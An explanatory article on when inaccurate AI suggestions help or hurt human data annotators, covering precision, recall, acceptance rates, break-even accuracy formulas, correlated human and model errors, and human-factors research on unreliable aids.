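# Can inaccurate AI suggestions still help human annotators?

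## What is being asked, and how help is measured

Data annotators add labels, judgements or new text to raw material, which developers then use to train or test computer systems. Annotators now often see a model's suggestions as they work, and some of those suggestions are wrong. The question is whether inaccurate suggestions can still leave annotators better off than no suggestions.

Annotators of medical notes turn what a doctor wrote into entries from a medical vocabulary. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the task with the note "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC. Will dc". "Pt" is the patient, not a physical therapist. "Carbo" is the cancer drug carboplatin, "ia" means that it went into an artery rather than a joint, and "TNBC" is triple-negative breast cancer. "Dc" means that the doctor will discontinue the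 drug, though in another note it could mean discharge from hospital. The annotator picks out each stretch of text that needs a label (a span) and finds the matching concept among more than 400,000. In the paper's tool, highlighting "carbo" brings up ten suggested concepts, and the annotator can search for carboplatin if it is not among them. "TNBC" already has a box around it and a label, which the annotator can accept with one click, edit or delete.

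A suggestion is any output a model shows a person while they are producing a label, a text, code or a judgement. A correct suggestion may save the annotator a search, but a wrong one wastes some of their time if they notice it and puts a wrong label into the data if they don't.

### Why the labels matter

Developers use annotated data both to build and to evaluate AI systems (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, 2026). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes its best-known use in training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators rank several possible outputs, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

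*PRIMEAPE* (2026) is a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers. Its 15 annotators compare two responses for relevance, naturalness and truthfulness, choose one or declare a tie, and write down why. They average 12 minutes an example at about $25 an hour, so each annotation costs roughly $5 in pay, which is why a project might want a machine to do part of the work.

A model trained on wrong labels learns the wrong thing, and errors in a test set cause correct answers to be marked wrong. Levy and colleagues warn that if annotators accept a model's mistaken suggestions, those mistakes become training data for later models, which may then repeat them with more confidence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises a similar concern about testing, where a model's score may depend on reference labels that its own suggestions helped to shape.

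### Tasks and displays

How a suggestion can help annotators depends on their task. In some tasks, they choose a label for an item they are given, such as the species of a plant or the better of two answers. In others, they have to find what needs a label, such as every drug in a note or every pedestrian in an image, and they can fail simply by not looking in the right place. The medical note requires both finding and choosing. Annotators may also have to write something, such as a caption, a translation or a piece of code.

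Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, similarly distinguish decision tasks, which offer a finite set of options, from creation tasks, which call for an open-ended response. The distinction also affects scoring. A label can be marked right or wrong against a reference answer, but a sentence has many good translations, so someone has to judge how good a given translation is.

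Suggestions also reach people in different ways. Four displays cover most of the research:

- Pre-annotation. The model's answer is already in place and stands unless the person changes it. (Some tools, like the one for medical notes, also ask for a confirming click.)
- Shortlist. The person sees several suggested answers and may pick one or none.
- Suggestion on request. Nothing appears until the person asks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, put the advice behind a button in a task about swapping the starchiest ingredient of a meal for a lighter one.
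- Suggestion after the person's own answer. The person commits to an answer, then sees the model's output and may revise. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, annotators submit labels, a preference and an explanation before an AI-written comparison of the two responses appears.

Papers use different names for the timing of AI advice. The review *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) uses "AI-first" for advice that arrives with the problem and "AI-follow" for advice that arrives after the person's own attempt. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call these arrangements concurrent and sequential, and add a time-delayed version, where the advice appears after a pause.

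The usual reason for holding a suggestion back is to avoid anchoring, in which seeing an answer shifts a person's own judgement towards it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, gives this reason for revealing model labels only after annotators have made their initial judgements. By then the annotator has already done the whole job once, so the suggestion can improve the answer but can save little time.

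### What "low accuracy" can mean

A 60% accuracy figure doesn't show how a model is wrong in the other 40% of cases. Its top suggestion may be wrong, such as "physical therapist" for "Pt". If the tool shows a shortlist, a wrong first entry may do little harm as long as the right answer is fourth. It is worse if the right answer is missing, as when the list for "echo" contains ultrasonography but not echocardiogram, because annotators then can't get the item right by choosing from the list. A written draft can be correct except for one name or one line of code.

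In finding tasks, the model can also mark words that need no label or miss words that do. Unlike the other errors, a missed word gives the annotator no suggestion to reject.

Precision and recall distinguish these last two. Precision is the share of suggested items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that are suggested. Both require a gold standard, a set of reference answers, usually agreed on by experts, for scoring the work. A gold standard is only a proxy for the truth, which Harvey and colleagues note may be unknown or contested, and it can be incomplete. Levy and colleagues therefore checked labels that annotators had chosen but that were missing from their gold standard, and added the correct ones. They did this without knowing which annotator had chosen each label or what kind of help the annotator had.

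### Ten suggestions, scored

An invented example shows how the measures fit together. A note contains twelve terms labeled in the gold standard. A model pre-annotates ten items, and an annotator reviews them.

| What the model did | Number | What the annotator does |
|---|---|---|
| Right term, right label | 6 | Keeps 5, changes 1 to a wrong label |
| Right term, wrong label | 3 | Keeps 1, corrects 1, swaps 1 for another wrong label |
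| Marked a word that needs no label | 1 | Keeps it |
| Left out a term | 3 | Adds 1 with the right label, misses 2 |

The model's precision is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Its recall is 6 out of 12, or 50%. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the person keeps. Counting only suggestions kept without edits, it is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) gives two measures of error in reviewing. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that the annotator leaves in place, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that the annotator changes or rejects, here 1 out of 6, or about 17%. The recovery rate is the share of items with wrong suggestions on which the annotator still ends with the right answer, here only 1 out of 4, or 25%. This is lower than the 50% of wrong suggestions that the annotator rejected,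 because an annotator can reject a wrong suggestion without finding the right answer.

The annotator's final record has eleven marks, seven of them right, for a precision of 64% and a recall of 58%. Levy and colleagues split recall into two parts. Span recall is the share of terms the annotator marked, here 10 of 12. Label accuracy is the share of those marked terms that have the right label, here 7 of 10. Multiplying 10/12 by 7/10 gives the total recall, 7/12. A project can use the split to see whether its annotators need help with finding terms or with choosing labels.

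None of these numbers measures what the annotator would have answered alone, and papers differ on whether "over-reliance" takes that into account. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term for accepting incorrect advice (undercorrection) and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice (overcorrection). *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "over-reliance" only for cases where people give up a correct first answer for wrong advice. This narrower definition is closer to actual harm, since someone who would have been wrong anyway loses less by accepting a wrong suggestion. But researchers can directly observe over-reliance in this sense only when people answer before they see the advice.

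### Better than what?

The natural benchmark is the unaided baseline, which is the speed and quality of comparable people doing the same task without suggestions. Suppose these people take six minutes to annotate the note and get 8 of the 12 terms right. The assisted annotator took four minutes and got 7 right, while the model alone got 6 right almost instantly.

The assisted annotator therefore found one more term than the model and one fewer than an unaided colleague. Vaccaro and colleagues define human augmentation as assisted people outperforming people alone, and human-AI synergy as the combination outperforming both the person alone and the model alone. Steyvers and Kumar call the latter complementarity. The example shows neither on recall. The right comparison depends on the realistic alternative. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, assisted people should be compared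 with people working alone. A project that would otherwise use the raw model output should also check whether the reviewer improves on it.

Assistance also saves two minutes per note. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) put many kinds of outcome on one statistical scale, but warn that this does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent for practical decisions. In twelve minutes, an annotator can label three notes with assistance and get 21 labels right, or two notes without it and get 16 right. For a large training set, the assisted notes might be the better choice, provided that the extra errors are not all in the same direction. For a test set, where every label is used to score other people's work, they probably are not. Break-even accuracy, the suggestion accuracy at which assisted work equals the unaided baseline, can therefore differ between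 time and quality.

### Why acceptance and agreement are not enough

Acceptance rates are easy to collect, because the software logs them, and easy to over-read. Write *p* for the model's precision, *o* for overcorrection and *u* for undercorrection. Then

acceptance rate = *p*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *p*)*u*.

With the figures above, the acceptance rate is 0.6 × 5/6 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 70%. An annotator would also score 70% by keeping all six right suggestions and one wrong one, or by keeping all four wrong suggestions and half of the right ones. If annotators accept a larger share of suggestions than are right, they must have accepted some wrong ones. But an acceptance rate below the model's precision doesn't prove that they reviewed carefully. And if pre-annotations need no confirming click, an annotator who does nothing accepts all of them.

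For longer outputs, it is not obvious what to count. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) divides the number of completions accepted by the number shown. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024), a study of a coding assistant, argues that this is misleading because users can accept a suggestion and then delete or rewrite it. Its "strong acceptance rate" excludes suggestions that users later delete or edit by half or more. But even a heavily edited suggestion may have been useful as a template.

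Agreement between annotators is the other tempting substitute. Where no gold standard exists, two people can label the same items and compare. The simplest measure is the share of items on which they match, but some matches are luck. Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, sets out among other measures, corrects for that:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance. If two annotators each call 90% of terms a disease and 10% a drug, chance alone makes them match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. An observed agreement of 82% then gives a kappa of zero.

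Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes. Two annotators who both misread "dc" as "discharge" agree perfectly. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) makes the same distinction between reliability, which is consistency among annotators, and measuring what a project wants to measure, which consistent ratings may still fail to do. Suggestions make this problem worse because annotators who see the same wrong suggestion can make the same error. Beck and colleagues give this as a reason why agreement may overstate quality.

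### What different kinds of evidence can establish

If we make assumptions about how much effort it takes to check a suggestion and how likely annotators are to catch an error, we can work out when an imperfect suggestion should help, but we can't tell from theory alone whether real annotators fit those assumptions.

A researcher who randomly assigns people to work with or without suggestions, and checks their work against a gold standard, can attribute a difference in speed or quality to the suggestions. But such experiments may not resemble real work. Steyvers and Kumar observe that many laboratory studies use simulated advice, low-stakes problems and a single session. Simulated advice has errors placed at a preset rate, whereas real models tend to some degree to err on the same items as people. A reviewer may find those errors harder to catch than planted ones.

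Records from annotation projects and everyday tools show what people keep, edit and delete in real work, sometimes over long periods and with many users. But they seldom include a gold standard or a comparable group working without suggestions, and people who can switch a tool off are likely to use it most where it suits them. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that the work got better.

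## When a helper that is often wrong can still help

In the simplest case, a model suggests one label for each item and the annotator keeps it or changes it. Let *s* be the share of suggestions that are right, *a* the probability that the annotator keeps a right one, and *r* the recovery rate on the wrong ones. The accuracy of the assisted work is then

*s*·*a* + (1 − *s*)·*r*.

Suggestions improve quality if this is higher than *b*, the accuracy of the unaided baseline. Setting the two equal and solving for *s* gives

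break-even accuracy = (*b* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*).

Suppose people get 80% of items right on their own and keep 98% of a model's right suggestions. If they correct 60% of its wrong ones, the break-even accuracy, above which the model's suggestions help, is 0.20/0.38, or about 53%. A model that is right 60% of the time would raise their accuracy to 83%. If they correct only 40% of the wrong suggestions, the break-even accuracy is 69%, and the same model would lower their accuracy to 75%. If they correct 80% or more, there is no break-even point, because even wrong suggestions leave them no worse off than working alone.

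Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, also analyze assisted accuracy in terms of how often people keep right advice and override wrong advice. How much each matters depends on the model's accuracy. If the model is right 75% of the time, right suggestions outnumber wrong ones three to one, so keeping one percentage point more of the right advice makes up for overriding three points less of the wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives an example with a 75% accurate aid. Participants in its fourth experimental condition kept more of the right advice than those in the first (77% against 68%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (36% against 44%), but their accuracy was still higher, at about 67% against 62%. They mostly just agreed with the aid more often, and would have scored 75% by always agreeing.

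The acceptance rate alone doesn't determine *a* or *r*. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who follow two thirds of the recommendations of a model that is right two thirds of the time could be anywhere from 33% to 100% accurate. A higher *a* also doesn't have to mean a lower *r*. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the two varied separately across tasks and displays, and on questions from the US law school admission test, explanations written by a language model produced the highest *a* and the highest *r*.

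### Hard items are often hard for everyone

People who get 80% of all items right may do much worse on the items that the model gets wrong, since models tend to fail on items that people also find hard. We therefore have to split the baseline in the same way as the assisted results. If unaided people get a share *b*₁ right where the model is right and *b*₀ where it is wrong, the gain from suggestions is

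*s*(*a* − *b*₁) + (1 − *s*)(*r* − *b*₀).

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report figures for such a split in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Their raters worked on 3,957 items, which included questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from a model, in random order and with short rationales. The scores in the table are for the most common answer among three raters.

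| | Share of items | Unaided accuracy | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65.3% | 76.2% | 83.5% |
| Model wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |

On items the model got wrong, raters were right 20.6% of the time with its suggestions and 36.7% without them, a loss of 16 points. On items it got right, the suggestions raised raters' accuracy by 7 points. Using the overall baseline of 62.5% for both comparisons would overstate the loss as 42 points and the gain as 21, because unaided raters also did worse on the items the model got wrong. Weighted by the number of items, the raters gained 4.8 points and lost 5.6. If the four accuracy rates stayed the same, the model would have to be right on about 69% of items for the raters to break even.

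In another kind of help, a model divided the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. Raters' accuracy fell 14 points on items the model got wrong and rose 11.5 points on items it got right. Because the model was right on more than 60% of items, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause. They also split the items by the model's answer in a separate test, which could differ from the advice a rater saw.

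In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model helped people on a set of 122 low-confidence items even though it was right on only 46 of them. Seeing its two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 items and did not significantly change it on the other 76. People had little accuracy to lose on those 76, since they got only about a quarter right even with the suggestions.

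*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) directly counts the gains and losses from AI recommendations in reviews of court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. The gains outweighed the losses. A gain was a case where assisted reviewers followed a correct recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the point wrong. A loss was a case where assisted reviewers followed an incorrect recommendation and unassisted reviewers got the point right.

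### When suggestions save time

If a right suggestion saves *g* seconds compared with working alone, and a wrong one costs *l* extra seconds, suggestions save time on average when *s* is above

break-even accuracy = *l* / (*l* + *g*).

Suppose it takes 30 seconds to label a term from scratch and 10 seconds to check a suggestion. An annotator who accepts a right suggestion saves 20 seconds, and one who rejects a wrong suggestion and starts from scratch loses 10. In this simple case, the break-even accuracy is the time needed to check a suggestion divided by the time needed to label from scratch, which is 10/30, or 33%. If checking took 25 seconds, suggestions would have to be right 83% of the time to break even.

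Checking a suggestion is often quicker than working without one because recognizing an answer is easier than finding it. An annotator who sees "carbo" in a medical note may have to search for the drug, but if the tool displays "carboplatin", they only have to decide whether it fits. Checking can also be slow. The annotator has to read the whole note to make sure that a model has not missed any terms, and checking a factual claim can mean repeating the research behind it. Checking a label that marks a sentence as offensive takes the same work as judging the sentence without the label, so the suggestion can save little more than the effort of entering the answer.

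People don't always recognize the right answer when they see it, either. On some of Shi and colleagues' items, the model's top candidate was wrong but another candidate on its list was right. In those cases, raters who picked from the list chose the right candidate only 11% of the time on a dataset about deception by AI models, and 16% of the time on one about values.

An annotator who fails to notice a wrong suggestion saves as much time as if it had been right. In the example above, suppose annotators miss half of the wrong suggestions. They save 20 seconds on each one they miss and lose 10 on each one they catch, so the average wrong suggestion saves them 5 seconds. The work then gets faster however inaccurate the suggestions are, because annotators are leaving errors in. Wrong suggestions can also reduce both speed and accuracy. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making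 under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment in which people spent longer on items with wrong recommendations and were still less accurate on them.

### Combining two judgements

So far, the annotator has either kept a suggestion or replaced it. They can also treat it as evidence and move their own judgement partway towards it.

Suppose a person and a model each estimate the number of cells in an image. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the model's mean squared error is *m* times the person's, the average of the two estimates has a mean squared error (1 + *m*)/4 times the person's, as Bednarik and Schultze (2015) show in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. Averaging therefore helps as long as *m* is below 3, which means the model's typical error can be up to about 1.7 times the person's.

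Averaging a person's estimate with a model's can help because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If there are 100 cells and the person estimates 90 while the model estimates 120, their average of 105 is closer than either estimate. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions about combining opinions*, call it bracketing when two estimates fall on either side of the true value. If the person estimates 110 and the model 120, both are too high, and the person would do better to ignore the model.

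Someone who knows how accurate the model is can do better than a simple average. The best weight for the suggestion is 1/(1 + *m*), which leaves *m*/(1 + *m*) of the person's error variance. A model with nine times the person's error variance should get a weight of 10%, which reduces the person's error variance by 10%. Giving it equal weight would multiply that variance by 2.5. In theory, even a very poor independent estimate can help, but only if the person knows how poor it is. Bednarik and Schultze also describe an earlier model by Soll and Larrick, in which averaging usually beats choosing the estimate that seems better, except when one source is much better and easy to identify.

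Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, tested how people use such estimates. Thirty students guessed the dates of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then saw another student's guess and could revise their own. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, when the best weight would have been about 0.44. Their average error still fell from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Yaniv calculated that adding the missing 0.17 to the weight on every question would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. In a later experiment, a computer generated the advice by adding years to each student's own guess or subtracting them, so that half of the advice pointed towards the true date and half away from it. This advice carried no information of its own, and seeing it did not significantly improve the students' guesses.

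A yes/no question has no halfway answer, but people can still weigh a suggestion against the strength of their own impression. Signal detection theory measures how well someone can tell two kinds of item apart by a number called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of true cases that the person calls "yes", the false-alarm rate is the share of other cases that they also call "yes", and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of zero is guessing. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, derived the best performance that a group can achieve from the *d*′ of each member. For a person and an aid with independent errors, it is

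*d*′ combined = √(*d*′ person² + *d*′ aid²).

If "yes" and "no" are equally common and neither the person nor the aid favors either answer, a person who is 77% accurate has a *d*′ of 1.48, and a 60% accurate aid has a *d*′ of 0.51. Their combined *d*′ is 1.56, which gives 78% accuracy. An 85% accurate aid has a *d*′ of 2.07 and could bring the same person to 90%.

These figures assume that the aid shows how strong its evidence is and that the person weighs it perfectly. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes several simpler rules that people might follow instead. The table applies them to the person who is 77% accurate.

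| How the person uses the aid | With a 60% accurate aid | With an 85% accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs graded evidence ideally | 78% | 90% |
| Makes ideal use of a plain yes or no | 78% | 88% |
| Gives both sides' evidence equal weight | 76% | 90% |
| Always follows whichever is more accurate | 77% | 85% |
| Flips a coin when they disagree | 69% | 81% |
| Follows the aid as often as it is right | 67% | 84% |

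Someone who uses the weaker aid perfectly gains only one point, and careless use can lose ten. The 85% accurate aid improves results under every rule in the table, but flipping a coin or following the aid 85% of the time works less well than always following it. When Bartlett and McCarley tested people with a 93% accurate aid, their performance was closest to what the two least efficient rules predict.

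### When both make the same mistakes

All of these gains depend on the model's errors differing from the person's. If the errors in the cell-counting example had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would help only if the model's error variance was less than 1.7 times the person's, instead of three times. With perfectly correlated errors, the model would have to be better than the person. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, likewise found that groups of people reading a display of gauges together were better at telling two kinds of display apart when their information was independent than when it was partly shared.

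*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much independent evidence can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient, a positive result means a 6.5% chance of disease, so more than nine out of ten of the AI system's flags are wrong. But if both flag the same patient independently, the chance is 83%. The AI system's agreement adds almost nothing if it is based on the same feature of the same X-ray that the doctor relied on.

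A suggestion can make people's judgements worse if they don't allow for the overlap between their own evidence and the AI system's. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the system's evidence as entirely new, and so counts the shared part twice. A weak system helps this person if they already have less than half of its evidence. If they have more than half, the system makes their judgements worse unless it is accurate enough to make up for the double counting. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse on average from seeing the system's answer.

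*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that above a certain correlation between errors, no way of combining two judgements by their confidence can beat the better one. In its example, two radiologists who are each 75% accurate probably can't improve on working alone if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but they can if the correlation is 0.4.

In Shi and colleagues' data, errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two different models. Someone who always knew whether to trust the raters or the model could have reached 78% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. But on forecasting questions, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models' errors overlap too much with people's to meet its conditions for a reliable gain, and that prompting the models to err differently had little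 effect.

A shared mistake can also make people reject good advice. In the question-answering experiment from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams could consult two AI systems. When one of them confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team did not follow correct advice 64.5% of the time.

### Why the number of possible answers matters

A 60% accurate suggestion is only slightly better than a coin toss on an even yes/no question. Among 1,000 equally likely labels, it is 600 times better than a random guess. We can measure the difference in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle an even yes/no question. With *K* equally likely labels, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, a suggestion carries

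log₂ *K* − *H*(*s*) − (1 − *s*) log₂(*K* − 1)

bits. *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about whether the suggestion is right, −*s* log₂ *s* − (1 − *s*) log₂(1 − *s*), which is 0.97 bits at 60% accuracy. For a yes/no question, this leaves 1 − 0.97, or about 0.03 bits. For 1,000 labels, it leaves 9.97 − 0.97 − 3.99, or about 5 bits, which is as useful as narrowing the list to about 31 labels.

Agreement between a person and a model is also stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many labels. Suppose each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. On a yes/no question, both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong, and therefore agree, 16% of the time. An answer they agree on is therefore right only 69% of the time. With 1,000 labels, two wrong answers would rarely match, and an answer they agree on would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

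Real errors are uneven, though. A model is more likely to confuse carboplatin with cisplatin, a related cancer drug, than with a broken wrist. Suppose the 1,000 labels form 500 such pairs, and the model always picks the right pair but chooses the right member only 60% of the time. Its suggestions now carry about 9 bits of information. But an annotator who can already see that the drug is one of the two learns only 0.03 bits from the suggestion, just as with the yes/no question. Amin and colleagues also distinguish the information a suggestion contains from what it adds to a particular person's knowledge. For an annotator who doesn't know the vocabulary, a suggestion that narrows the choice to two drugs may save most of the work.

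### What the models leave out

In the break-even formulas, *a* and *r* are fixed, but annotators may pay less attention when most suggestions are right. Suppose a project replaces a 70% accurate model with an 80% accurate one, and annotators keep 98% of right suggestions from both. If they check the new model's suggestions less carefully and their recovery rate falls from 60% to 30%, label accuracy falls from 87% to 84% despite the better model. When suggestions are very poor, annotators may stop reading them and miss the good ones.

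Fatigue can change the rates during a session. An annotator may catch most errors in the first hour and few in the fourth, so a short test could make the break-even accuracy look lower than it is. But people also tire when they work without suggestions, so the baseline has to cover the same hours.

The theory of combining judgements assumes that the two opinions were formed separately. Yaniv's students wrote down their own answers before they saw any advice. Annotators who start from a pre-annotation may never form a separate opinion, and anchoring can lead them to make errors they wouldn't have made alone. Their errors then become correlated with the model's, even if they would otherwise have been independent.

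None of these calculations includes learning. Annotators may learn the vocabulary from correct suggestions or pick up mistakes from wrong ones. They may get better at correcting the AI as they discover where it tends to fail, or lose the practice they need to correct it. Amin and colleagues suggest adding learning to their model as a next step, since people who use a system repeatedly could learn how much its evidence overlaps with their own.

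## Unreliable aids in the laboratory: is there a threshold?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested unreliable aids for decades. Most of these aids are detectors that give an alarm when they find a threat and otherwise stay silent. A person who can see the same information decides whether to trust the detector. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of many such experiments and concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time tends to be worse than no aid.

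### Where the 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon drew 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from what they counted as 20 studies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) reexamined the analysis in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and counted 16 studies. To qualify, a study had to include an unaided condition and let people see all the raw information that the aid used. It also had to report how often the aid was right, and its participants had to know, from training or instructions, that the aid made mistakes.

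Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2, when an aid was significantly better or worse than another aid that had already scored 1 or −1. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

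These scores record whether a difference was significant but not how large it was, so a trivial gain in a big study counts for more than a large gain in a small one. Rein and colleagues replaced them with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the aided and unaided averages divided by the standard deviation. They also dropped seven of the studies, mostly because these had no comparable unaided condition or had averaged several aids together, and added three others. Their line, based on 34 comparisons from 12 studies, was

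*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64,

which crosses zero at 65%. That is close to the original figure, but much less certain than the original interval suggests. When Rein and colleagues resampled their data a million times, the 95% interval for the crossing point ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in *d*.

Much of the rest may come from the other tasks people had to do. The table groups the 34 comparisons by whether the measured task was the person's only one.

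| Task being measured | Comparisons | Reliability of the aids | Range of *d* | Worse than no aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only task | 19 | 67–98% | 0.13 to 6.46 | 0 |
| The main task of several | 3 | 67–88% | 0.00 to 0.49 | 0 |
| A lesser task of several | 12 | 60–80% | −2.37 to 0.97 | 9 |

All nine negative results came from two studies by the same research group, in which people flew a simulated aircraft or drone while using the aid. Rein and colleagues note that without these two studies there would be no crossover to estimate. People with a single task did better with every aid they used, but none of those aids was less than 67% reliable. We therefore can't tell from these data how a 60% reliable aid affects someone doing a single task, as annotators usually do.

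### Reliable at what?

Reliability in these studies is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly flags nothing, so it can differ greatly from precision. One visual search aid in Rein and colleagues' data was 75% reliable, but only 23% of the places it marked contained a target. People still did much better with it than without it (*d* was 1.02 in one comparison and 1.84 in another). Across the studies, Rein and colleagues found no significant relationship between an aid's benefit and either its precision or its recall.

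The FAA had commissioned the analysis to judge a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft will come too close. Most pairs of aircraft never do. The tool was above the 65% mark if it got credit for every pair it correctly ignored, and below it if it got no credit for them. A tool that marks terms in medical notes poses the same problem. Most words in a note need no label, so a model that marked nothing would be right about most of them.

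The threshold also comes mainly from yes/no judgments, where guessing can be 50% accurate and a 70% accurate suggestion carries far less information than it would with 1,000 possible labels. The studies also had to give people all the information available to the aid. But an annotator who doesn't know the vocabulary may find in the suggestion a term they would otherwise have to search for.

Finally, the line mixes comparisons of error rates with comparisons of response times, which can have different break-even points. It is also unclear what 70% reliable would mean for a written draft, since a draft with one wrong sentence can still save someone the work of writing the other nine. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning about weak alarms for busy operators, but not a minimum accuracy for suggested labels or text.

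### An aid that is barely better than guessing

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) tested aids on both sides of the supposed threshold. Participants made yes/no judgments either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The 85% and 96% aids improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, but the 60% aid did not.

As the previous section showed, even ideal use of a 60% aid gains little on a yes/no question. The table gives the best accuracy that a person who is 84% accurate alone could reach with each aid, if their errors are independent of the aid's:

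| Aid | Best possible accuracy | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% reliable | 85% | 1 point |
| 85% reliable | 92% | 8 points |
| 96% reliable | 98% | 14 points |

Someone who ignores the 60% aid loses at most one point, compared with 14 for the 96% aid. People tend to give too little weight to any aid, and they lose less by doing so when the aid is worse. Bartlett and McCarley call the result ironic because people came close to ideal performance with the nearly useless aid and fell far short of it with the aids that could have helped them most.

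Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments measured the shortfall with a good aid. They recruited 113 adults at Flinders University in Australia, who played geologists sorting a mineral into a blue strain and an orange one. Each sample was an image of random dots, and each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant color. Participants were told that the aid was right 93% of the time, and after every answer they saw whether they had been correct.

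Participants' accuracy rose from about 84% to 90% with the aid, but they would have scored 93% by copying its answers. Their ability to tell the two strains apart (*d*′) rose by 0.48 to 0.58 in the three experiments, while ideal use of the aid's graded evidence would have raised it by about 1.5. In one experiment, the aid gave each answer with a number showing how strong its evidence was, and in another it gave only the color. The number made no detectable difference, although participants could have used it to judge when the aid was likely to be wrong. Awarding points for correct answers didn't bring them much closer to the ideal either.

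Later experiments found the same pattern. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) gave 127 people tasks of varying difficulty and aids of varying reliability. People fell furthest short of ideal use when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they most needed to rely on it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found inefficient use in a more realistic setting.

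One possible explanation is that people can't tell which of the aid's answers are wrong. Carragher and Hancock (2022) made the wrong answers easier to spot in a face-matching task, where participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In some cases, the simulated recognition system made mistakes only on pairs that people working alone got right more than 89% of the time. Participants still often left the system's mistakes uncorrected and overruled many of its correct decisions. They did better with the system than without it in all five experiments, but never matched the system alone, which was more than 90% accurate.

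For annotation, these results suggest that a weak yes/no suggestion is probably not worth displaying. They are less informative about whether it does harm, because Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 participants knew the aid's accuracy and got feedback on every item. That gave them a good chance to learn how much to trust it. An annotator creating the reference labels can't get such feedback, because nobody knows the right answers yet.

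### False alarms against misses

Two aids can both be 60% reliable but make opposite errors. A detector that gives an alarm on slight evidence catches most threats but raises many false alarms, while one that needs strong evidence raises few false alarms but misses more threats. Human factors researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well while the aid is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, while misses should reduce reliance and lead people to spend more time checking for themselves.

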